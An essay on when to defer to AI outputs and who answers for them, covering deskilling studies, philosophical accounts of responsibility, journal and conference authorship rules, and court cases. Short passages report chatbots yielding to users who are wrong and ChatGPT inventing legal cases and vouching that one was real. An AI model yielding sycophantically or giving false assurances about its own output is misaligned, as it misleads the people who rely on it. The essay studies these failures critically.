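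*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished physics research calculations collected from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

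A faulty answer key limits how good a system can appear. If 5 percent of the key's answers are wrong, and the questions are too hard for anyone to hit on the same wrong answer by chance, a perfect system will score 95 percent. A system that is right 96 percent of the time will score about 91 percent. Someone who trusts the key will conclude that the specialists are better than both systems, when they are worse.

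Chandra and colleagues could correct the answer key because the specialists could recheck their calculations and find the mistakes. Finding a mistake is a better reason to change an answer than disagreement from a system with a good record. But a check that covers only the answers where the system and the key disagree will miss any question they both got wrong in the same way. Shared errors like this are unlikely when the answer is a long number, unless both relied on the same faulty formula. They are much more likely with yes-or-no questions, or when a system has learned from the people who grade it.

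In fields where nobody can check an answer by redoing a calculation or waiting for events, it may be impossible to tell a system that has surpassed the experts from one that is wrong. The system's record on other questions is some evidence, but people may have been able to settle those questions because they were easier.

### The cost of lost skill

A person who always defers may lose the ability to judge for herself. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Their centers had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from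 28.4 to 22.4 percent. This was not a randomized trial, so changes in the patients or the season might explain the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a growth of at least five millimeters.

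| | Before using AI | While using AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After both groups stopped using it, neither was clearly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The results for the experienced doctors are precise enough to make a loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. Perhaps these doctors kept their skill because the AI hadn't helped them much and they never came to depend on it. The evidence so far doesn't show that losing skill is inevitable, but both studies are small, and neither shows what happens after ten years.

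Lost skill would matter even if the program were always available. Suppose Ruth's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent. If her errors are independent of the program's, their disagreements will rise from 230 to 320 in every 1,000 scans, but the number of the program's 50 errors that those disagreements reveal will fall from 40 to 35. The hospital would have to order more tests to catch fewer errors. If she has also learned to read scans from the program, she may have picked up some of its mistakes, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that a reading is correct.

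Lange thinks his approach reduces the danger, because users have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. That seems optimistic if such reasons are rare. A more reliable way to stay in practice is to form an opinion before seeing the system's, but this can lead to worse decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who gave their own first. A hospital may have to accept slightly worse decisions on some cases so that its doctors can still check the program on others.

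In theoretical physics, the concern is about people who haven't acquired the skill yet. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their problems would until recently have made good first research projects. They think supervisors should no longer assign them to beginners unless everyone understands that the aim is to work through the problem, not to get the result. A student who does this will spend days on an answer that an agent could produce for a few dollars, but she may learn to find the kind of mistake the specialists had to find in their own solutions.

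## What it takes to be accountable for a claim

Suppose Ruth's program classifies a shadow on a scan as harmless. She accepts the classification because the program is right more often than she is, but the shadow turns out to be a tumor. The patient asks why the hospital told him he was healthy. Ruth can describe the program's record, but neither she nor the company that built it can explain why it classified this shadow as harmless.

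A person is epistemically accountable for a claim if others may demand its grounds from her and she bears consequences if those grounds were bad. This applies a more general idea to claims. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls an agent accountable to a "forum" if the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent and impose sanctions. The forum might be a court, a scientific community or a single patient. Accountability for a claim has four parts:

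1. There is someone whom others can ask about the claim.
2. She can supply its grounds.
3. She can correct or withdraw the claim if the grounds turn out to be bad.
4. She bears some cost if she made the claim on bad grounds.

A teacher normally meets all four conditions. Students can make her defend what she says, and persistent errors will damage her reputation. *Epistemic accountability*, a page of notes on AI in education, argues that learners depend on such features without noticing them, and that generative AI lacks them.

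A chatbot can seem to meet the first three conditions, since it answers questions about its claims, gives reasons and often backs down when a user objects. But chatbots also tend to back down when the user is wrong, so a withdrawal is poor evidence that the claim was bad. The reasons may have had nothing to do with the answer, and the correction may not outlast the conversation. Citations help only if, as *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out, users can tell whether a source supports the specific claim and can challenge the output if it doesn't. Nor does a chatbot face consequences for being wrong. Nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse, as *No One to Blame* (2026) notes, so only a person or an organization can be accountable for its outputs.

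### Blame, liability and causing harm

Being accountable for a claim is different from causing the harm it did, and from being legally liable for that harm. A scratch on a scanner's detector might cause a wrong verdict, but a scratch can't give grounds for the verdict. The hospital's insurer may have to pay the patient, although it never made any claim about his scan.

Blame is harder to separate from accountability. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the driver is still answerable, because he caused the accident and anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. If the parents ask, he has to tell them what he did and how he tried to drive safely. Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, say that he isn't answerable, since the accident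 doesn't reflect his judgement. Kiener replies that a driver who dismissed the child's death as bad luck would disrespect the parents, and that the best explanation is that he owed them an answer.

Similarly, a radiologist may examine a scan carefully, have good grounds for calling it clear and still be wrong. She then has to tell the patient what she relied on, but he has no reason to blame her. Epistemic accountability doesn't require harm, though. If she hardly looks at the scan, she has bad grounds for calling it clear, even if the patient is healthy.

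### Four claims that conflict

Opaque systems make it hard to say who could be accountable. The following reconstruction of the difficulty isn't any one author's, but it draws on several of them. Each of these claims is plausible:

1. It is right to act on a claim only if there is someone whom it is fair to hold accountable for it.
2. It is fair to hold someone accountable for a claim only if she can assess its grounds.
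3. Nobody can assess the grounds of a strongly opaque output.
4. It is sometimes right to act on a strongly opaque output.

These claims can't all be true. If it is right to act on the program's verdict about one scan, then it is fair to hold someone accountable for that verdict, and that person can assess its grounds. But if the verdict is strongly opaque, nobody can assess its grounds.

Some people would stop acting on such outputs. Cynthia Rudin recommends using only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and calls it a myth that more accurate models always have to be less interpretable. Her evidence concerns structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and blood pressures, where simple models often do about as well as complex ones. A scan consists of pixels, so her advice may not help Ruth much.

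Others would accept that sometimes nobody is accountable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that having nobody responsible isn't necessarily a problem. Society already deals with some accidents by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance. That may be enough for a damaged car, but an insurance payment doesn't give the patient the grounds for the verdict, correct the verdict, or warn the next patient.

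Engineers may also be able to make the grounds for a claim accessible. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents provide an audit trail of their evidence, their tools and how they vetted their sources, clear enough for others to prove a conclusion wrong. An output with a faithful trail of this kind would no longer be strongly opaque. There would then be fewer problem cases, but this wouldn't help with the outputs that remain opaque.

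Most of the philosophical debate is about whether a person accountable for a claim must be able to assess the grounds for it. The debate began with cases in which people depend on other people.

### Trust between scientists

Hardwig argued that experts depend on one another just as his layman depends on an expert, without being able to judge the evidence. He describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took another 50 or so. The physicists then split into five groups to analyze the results, measuring 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

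A layman who can't assess an expert's evidence can still ask whether she is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for her colleagues. Hardwig thinks these questions matter more to laymen than to an expert's peers, who can test her arguments directly. In a later paper he called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, calls the position that grew out of Hardwig's work the "necessary trust view". On this view, scientists have to trust their colleagues, who could betray them, rather than merely rely on them as they would on a machine. They trust one another not to invent data or steal ideas, and to make acceptable choices between risks, for instance when deciding how much evidence is enough. Peer review and careful record-keeping limit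 the need for trust but don't remove it, because both depend on people doing them honestly.

Ordinary instruments fit this view well. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.

### Koskinen's argument and the ways out she rejects

Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks these networks of trust. Her argument goes roughly like this:

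1. When scientists depend on something they can't check, they need to be able to trust a person who takes responsibility for it.
2. To take full responsibility for an instrument, a person has to understand how it works.
3. Nobody, including the developers, fully understands how essentially opaque AI systems reach their results.
4. So nobody can take full responsibility for these systems.
5. But scientists depend on them, so the necessary trust view doesn't fit science as people now practise it.

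She doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using AI. Her conclusion is that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how AI-based science produces knowledge.

One response is to settle for reliability, as Durán and Formanek do. Koskinen agrees that they describe well how scientists justify using opaque systems, but objects that they don't address who is responsible. She also points out how strangely a system can fail, citing a small, colorful patch that researchers designed, which makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works.

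Another response is to let the AI system play a colleague's role without treating it as a full agent. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that the Hubble telescope, its computers and its staff produce knowledge together, but that only the people are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. That account works for a telescope because it is somebody's job to understand each part and keep it working, but nobody can fully do that job for an opaque classifier. Koskinen says the classifier would become a "quasi-agent", on which scientists depend as they depend on colleagues, although it can't take responsibility as a colleague can.

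Philosophers have also suggested that a scientist and her instrument can form a single "extended" agent, for which she takes responsibility. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require her to be able to notice if something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a less obvious error. Andy Clark drops the requirement, because people don't monitor their own memories either. But science has stricter standards than everyday life, and historians, for example, don't accept recollections without question. A scientist who uses a familiar microscope without thinking about it can also stop and explain how it works, or find someone who can, but nobody can explain how an opaque system works.

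### Peters's reply

Peters thinks people can take responsibility without full understanding if they can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

Peters's first example is a three-year-old. The child's brain is more complex than any existing AI, and his parents often don't know why he does things, but they are commonly liable if he damages something. The law varies, though, and in England and Germany, for instance, parents are generally liable only if they failed to supervise the child properly. This makes the example more useful to Peters, because such parents answer for how they supervised the child, not for knowing what went on in his brain.

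Peters's other example is the researcher herself. Koskinen accepts that scientists are not fully aware of their own thinking. If taking responsibility for something required fully understanding it, nobody could take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions, not even the researcher, which is absurd.

Koskinen had anticipated part of this. She says that scientists accept a colleague's claim because of a public justification that others can examine, however the colleague arrived at the idea. Peters answers that such justifications are often after-the-fact rationalizations, and that software can produce similar explanations for an AI system's outputs. This answer is weak. A chemist's published measurements support her conclusion even if she first believed it for some other reason. But an explanation of why a classifier labeled a shadow harmless gives little reason to believe the label unless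 it identifies something that distinguishes harmless shadows from tumors.

He is more convincing about the ways scientists police one another. They developed training, replication and reporting guidelines because human minds are opaque. Developers can test, audit and constrain opaque models too, although he admits that the arrangements may not yet be as good. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, similarly recommend relying on models and reserving trust for people and organizations, so that it stays clear who is responsible. They discuss Katherine Hawley's account of trust, which doesn't require goodwill or shared values. Passengers can trust a pilot because she has committed to flying them safely and they can count on her to do it. A company that commits to monitoring its model could earn this kind of trust without understanding everything in the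 model.

Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would excuse developers, since they could always say they didn't fully understand their own product. This is a serious objection, because a company shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by building something harder to understand.

Koskinen's point about choices between risks still partly holds. A developer who sets a program to raise more false alarms so that it misses fewer tumors can defend that choice. But if a program misses more tumors in patients with implants, probably nobody chose that. It is fair to ask the developers why they didn't test for it, though some weaknesses will be as hard to anticipate as the toaster patch.

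### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised a similar problem about actions. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally transfers control of a machine to its user by explaining in a manual how the machine will behave. The manual can be implicit, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

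A machine that learns may do things its manufacturer could not have predicted. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The executive didn't control the elevator, and the manufacturer could not have foreseen the delay. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's action to be responsible for it. He doesn't think we can realistically give up these machines.

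Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to avoid false alarms. If the program diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient, he thinks the programmer isn't responsible, provided people knew the program's limits beforehand. Having an expert confirm each diagnosis would close this responsibility gap, but the program is meant for places without one.

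He also argues that statistics don't settle the question of responsibility, because even if 97 percent of elevators perform almost perfectly, this doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator won't fail. But accountability doesn't require a guarantee, and a human pathologist can't give one either. A good record can show that it was reasonable to rely on a machine. If the machine then makes a mistake, nobody may be to blame, but someone still has to justify having used it.

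Matthias allows for this in his footnotes. He says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without proper warnings, and that society as a whole can decide to accept a risky technology for its benefits. The responsibility gap he describes concerns control over a single action, and people can lack that control while still having plenty of control over whether and how they use the machine.

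Kiener thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. Suppose Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up on a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan, the owner, has fitted tires that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan both have to answer for it, and that neither can use the other's responsibility as an excuse. A real car would also involve testers, regulators, interface designers and executives. Demanding answers from all of them is impractical, but picking out one or two would be arbitrary and unjust.

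### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often find someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the blame for an accident can fall on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

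One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

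Elish sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. The safety driver's job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced a possible manslaughter charge, while people discussing the case could easily overlook those who had designed both the car and the driver's job.

A hospital could put Ruth in this position by having her sign every verdict. If she has a minute for each scan and no way of knowing where the program tends to fail, her signature gives the patient someone to complain about but hardly any protection. She would be held responsible for errors without being able to justify the verdicts or do much to prevent mistakes. *No One to Blame* warns against both this and the opposite failure, in which accountability is spread over so many people that no one has to answer.

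### Answering for the process

The four claims conflict only if "grounds" means the same thing in each. People can assess the grounds for relying on the program, such as its record on similar scans and recent checks, even though nobody can assess how it got from the pixels of a scan to its verdict. Similarly, Levent Alpöge can't fully explain his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but he can point anyone who doubts the theorem to the checks in Lean.

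So it seems fair to hold people accountable for choosing, testing and monitoring an opaque system, even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, criticizes philosophers for concentrating on whom to blame after something has gone wrong. She thinks that deciding responsibly includes evaluating one's reasons for believing an opaque system's output before acting on it. She imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she can't see. A program with a high success rate estimates how likely the animal is to be a dog and not a wolf. Unknown to her, the program recognizes wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs.

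Kiener lists the duties of the different people involved with a self-driving car, and a hospital could divide the work similarly. Suppose Omar is the medical director of Ruth's hospital and Lena is the physicist who monitors the program.

| Who | What they answer for | What they should be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Building and testing the program, and describing it honestly | Results for each kind of scan and patient, known weaknesses, changes in each version |
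| Omar | Choosing the program and deciding how staff use it | A trial on the hospital's own patients, a comparison with alternatives, the time staff have for each scan |
| Lena | Checking that it still works | Regular audits against confirmed diagnoses, and what she did about bad results |
| Ruth | Her own reading and what she tells the patient | Any evidence the program lacked, and her reason for accepting or overruling its verdict |

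Who is at fault depends on what happened. If the company knew that the program missed tumors near implants and didn't say so, the company is at fault. If the hospital bought a new scanner and Lena never repeated her tests, she may be at fault, or Omar may be if he refused her the time. Ruth is at fault if she ignored an old scan that clearly contradicted the verdict. If everyone did their work well, the patient may have been one of the people for whom a good program was wrong. He should still get an explanation, and perhaps compensation, but nobody needs to take the blame.

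Lena can't conclude much from a single error. If the program is right about 95 percent of scans, she should expect about 10 errors in a sample of 200. If she finds 20, she should be alarmed, because a program that was still that accurate would make 20 or more errors in fewer than one sample in 300. It would be unfair to hold her accountable for each wrong verdict, but if she did nothing after a result like that, we could fairly ask her why.

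Ruth also has to be careful about what she claims. If she tells the patient, "There is no tumor," he may reasonably think she has medical grounds for saying so. She could instead tell him that she wasn't sure herself, that the program found no tumor, and how often it is right about scans like his. She can assess and supply the grounds for that claim. Kim (2026), in *Epistemic Architecture of Accountable Artificial Agents*, complains that AI agents can produce correct outputs without a principled explanation of why a given judgement was permitted. The hospital could at least explain why it permitted staff to act on the program's verdict, even though it couldn't explain the verdict.

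### Where this isn't enough

When duties are divided, the patient can end up going from office to office while each person shows him that she did her part. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists this "problem of many hands" among the barriers to accountability for AI, along with organizations' incentives to avoid transparency. Kiener suggests that people can take responsibility by declaring that they do, so that others can demand answers from them without choosing them arbitrarily. Omar could do this before the hospital starts using the program. He wouldn't be a crumple zone, because he would have the authority to get records from Lena and the company, correct a diagnosis and switch the program off.

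A good process also doesn't remove the need to correct individual outputs. A program's accuracy on most scans doesn't help the patient whose tumor it missed. Once someone discovers the tumor, somebody has to correct his record, arrange his treatment and find out whether other patients with similar scans are at risk.

Sometimes people are entitled to reasons about their own case as well. A patient may be satisfied with a diagnosis that is very likely to be correct. But if a court sends a man to prison partly because of a program's risk score, he can object that the court should justify the decision by what he did. Showing that the program is accurate on other people doesn't answer that objection.

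Finally, someone can answer for a process only if she can find out how well it works. Lena can compare the program's verdicts with biopsies and later scans. But if a company uses an opaque system to advise governments on questions that nobody can settle for decades, its staff can document every step and still have little idea whether the advice is good. They can answer for having followed the procedure, but that gives the governments hardly any reason to believe the advice.

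## How journals, courts and regulators make someone answer for AI claims

Ruth's hospital can decide for itself who answers for its program, but journals, courts and regulators have to make rules for people they have never met. Several of these rules now apply to claims that AI systems produce. For each rule we can ask who must answer, what that person must be able to show, and what happens if the claim is wrong. A rule that names someone and punishes errors, but requires that person to show very little, provides someone to blame without giving anyone a better reason to believe the claim.

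### Why an AI system can't be an author

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet four conditions:

1. She contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analyzing or interpreting its data.
2. She drafted the work or revised it critically for its intellectual content.
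3. She approved the final version.
4. She agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

A chatbot could arguably meet the first two conditions, but ICMJE excludes chatbots under the last because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". People therefore have to answer for whatever AI contributed and describe how they used it, in the methods section if it analyzed data and in the acknowledgments if it only helped with the writing. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026.

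The Computational Complexity blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which also holds that AI tools can't be authors. Kaebnick, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023) describe the usual argument for this position, that authors must be accountable for what they write and AI tools can't be.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a reader who wants answers needs only one author who can give them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, requires every author to be an identifiable human being who takes full responsibility for all the content. But it lets authors who die before publication stay on the list if their estate or next of kin gives permission. If the living authors can answer for a dead colleague's part of the work, they could presumably answer for a chatbot's part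 too. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the mathematician Michael Harris's blog Silicon Reckoner, quotes the ACM's rules, and one reader argues in the comments that the ACM should allow AI co-authors for a similar reason.

Another reader gives a better defense of the ban on AI authors, arguing that whoever gets credit for a publication's strengths should also take the blame for its faults. A scientist who must accept blame to get credit has a reason to check the work before she signs it. She would have less reason to be careful if she could pass the blame to a co-author that nobody can punish.

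The ban on AI authors doesn't ensure that a paper's claims are well supported, because someone can agree to be accountable for a text she has barely read. ICMJE tells authors to review AI output carefully, since it can sound authoritative even when it's wrong, but its authorship criteria don't require proof that they did. The rule works mainly after publication, when one author is supposed to remain available to answer criticism and the journal can correct or retract the paper.

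ICMJE expects each author to know which colleagues are responsible for which parts and to have confidence in their integrity, but not to be able to check everything. The 99 physicists in Hardwig's example could meet that standard. But it makes little sense to speak of a model's integrity, so authors need other evidence for the parts a model produced, such as tests of its output.

### Proofs signed by a company

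Mathematicians have had to consider papers whose central ideas came entirely from a machine. In June 2026, a working group of 16 people, including mathematicians, philosophers and historians, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration recommends that responsibility for correct arguments and complete citations remain "exclusively with the human authors", and that mathematicians give neither credit nor responsibility to automated systems.

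In a comment next to his signature on the Leiden Declaration, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney supports its emphasis on human understanding but calls it "already (!) unrealistic" to allow only human authors.

AI companies had already begun to list authors who were not people. In May 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The paper's only author was "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck, who works there, said the whole company had achieved the result and it would be wrong to single out the few people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Anthropic then announced a disproof of its own, and a reader commented on the blog Computational Complexity that "Claude" was now an author too.

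OpenAI defended its choice that summer when it released ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which its staff helped to write up and formalize in Lean. But it argues that an author list should honestly reflect how a result came about, and that naming human authors for a proof an AI system generated by itself would be a misrepresentation. A drafter of the Leiden Declaration described this to Silicon Reckoner as taking "all responsibility and no credit", and called it clever and extremely political.

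OpenAI has a point about honesty. The ACM doesn't allow collective authorship, so to publish in an ACM journal the company would have to name individuals who each made a substantial intellectual contribution. If a model produced the whole argument, perhaps no person made one. People who chose the problem or reworked the manuscript might qualify, but if they don't, the company can't honestly name anyone as an author. The ICMJE, which sets guidelines for medical journals, does allow a group's name on a paper, as long as the group also identifies the members who take responsibility as authors.

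A company's name on a paper gives readers someone to hold responsible. The company can correct the paper after the people who worked on it have left, and it has money and a reputation to lose. But a mathematician with a question about a particular step doesn't know whom to ask, and perhaps no one at the company could answer her.

A dispute over credit soon tested what OpenAI had taken responsibility for. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians object that two of the most exciting proofs among the ten results used recent ideas without proper credit. One concerns how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that it depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. The other proof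 combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result for the problems in at least a decade.

Lean can't detect this kind of fault, because it can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms but not who first had the idea. Authors normally accept responsibility for more than correctness. ICMJE, for example, also requires them to answer for originality. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best in the paper to credit earlier work and that the company's publicity was the problem.

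Accountability partly worked here. People knew whom to complain to, and OpenAI changed its announcement and said it would update the paper. But it was outside experts who found the problems, after reading nearly 250 pages. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten proofs cost roughly $2,000 at its usual prices. When claims are this cheap to produce, a rule that relies on other people to find the faults leaves most of the work to them.

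The Leiden Declaration has no penalties, but some of its advice would help readers more than any rule about names. It suggests that mathematical organizations might require a human description of the central arguments in a result found by AI, and formal verification where appropriate. Together, these would give readers both understanding and certainty.

### Saying how AI was used

Disclosure rules require authors to say what they used AI for. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. In 6 percent, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may also have become more willing to mention AI, so the figures don't show exactly how fast its use has grown.

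Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosure of AI use, and that researchers should treat it as an integral part of their work, not a chore. His own essay shows the level of detail he wants. He wrote all the text himself, but used a model to find examples and legal precedents, check facts, help with the bibliography and supply words he could define but not recall.

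A disclosure like this helps a reader see where to look for errors. If a model suggested the precedents, for instance, she might check that they exist and support the point, which she needn't do if it only corrected the grammar. But a disclosure isn't evidence that a claim is true, and others can rarely check whether the disclosure is complete. If reviewers thought less of papers that disclose AI use, the rule would also put honest authors at a disadvantage to those who kept quiet.

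### Explaining the work on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further with new rules for its 2027 meeting, which the committee calls experiments. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk.

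In its call for papers, STOC requires all authors to be human and makes them fully responsible for what they submit. Submissions are no longer anonymous to reviewers, partly because the organizers want authors to stand behind their work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and every submission becomes public.

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors also have to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them appears on screen and explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the hardest steps. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. The video must not correct an error or supply a proof that the paper lacks. STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if no video arrives by the deadline. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

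This video requirement is one of the few rules that make authors show in advance that they can give grounds for a claim. Signing a form takes a few seconds, but someone who doesn't understand a difficult proof will find it hard to explain for 20 minutes. The test is imperfect because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody interrupts a recording with questions. A short live interview would reveal more but be much harder to arrange for so many papers. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

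However, understanding a proof doesn't make it correct, and someone can have excellent reasons to believe a theorem without being able to explain its proof. Alpöge might have struggled to make such a video about the Riemann hypothesis. STOC's rule makes sense for a conference, where people meet to learn from one another, but it would be a much worse test than Lean of whether a theorem is true.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

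A US federal court rule written long before chatbots existed also covers lawyers' use of AI. A lawyer who signs a court document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. Another lawyer signed the document without checking the citations.

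In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to the real judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the invented decisions. The judge objected that the lawyers had failed to check ChatGPT's output and had then stood by the cases after the airline and the court questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

This rule requires good grounds. A lawyer can supply them without knowing how ChatGPT works, because she can look up the decision in a few minutes and read it. Schwartz's test was worthless because he used ChatGPT to check itself, as Roxanne did with her fuel gauge.

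The threat of punishment hasn't been enough to make every lawyer check. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 decisions from around the world about material that AI had invented, many of them involving people who had no lawyer. Some judges have imposed harsher penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the authorities that license lawyers, because she thought fines and embarrassment weren't working. Far more people now use chatbots, and courts have learned to look for invented citations, so the growing number of cases doesn't show that the rule is useless. But enforcing it depends heavily on somebody on the other side noticing the invented material.

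### A company and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't grant reductions after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that gave the correct policy.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate,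 and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the view that people should answer for choosing and monitoring a system. Nobody had to explain why the chatbot gave that answer. The airline's staff were far better placed than a grieving customer to test the chatbot against the airline's written policy.

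Such rulings may not make chatbots more accurate if few customers complain. If only one misled passenger in a hundred complained and won the same damages as Moffatt, each false answer would cost the airline about 6.50 dollars on average, which may be less than the cost of preventing it. The airline could therefore still have little incentive to test its chatbot, even though the ruling compensated Moffatt.

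### A secret risk score

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge may consider a score that the defendant can't examine. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a car used in a drive-by shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk to reoffend, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated the program's weighting of factors as a trade secret.

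Loomis couldn't see how his score was calculated because the company kept its method secret, though it could have disclosed it. The court nevertheless upheld his sentence in 2016, reasoning partly that he could check whether the information about him was accurate. But it ruled that a score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Judges must also receive written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders and not individuals, and that no one had completed a study validating the program for Wisconsin's population.

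Under this rule, the judge must answer for the sentence by giving reasons in open court. That is some protection, but she doesn't need the score if her other reasons are enough for the sentence, and if they aren't, part of the sentence rests on something that neither she nor the defendant can examine. The warnings describe the gaps in the evidence but don't fill them. The court could have required a validation study before anyone used the scores, which would have done more than the warnings to secure good grounds.

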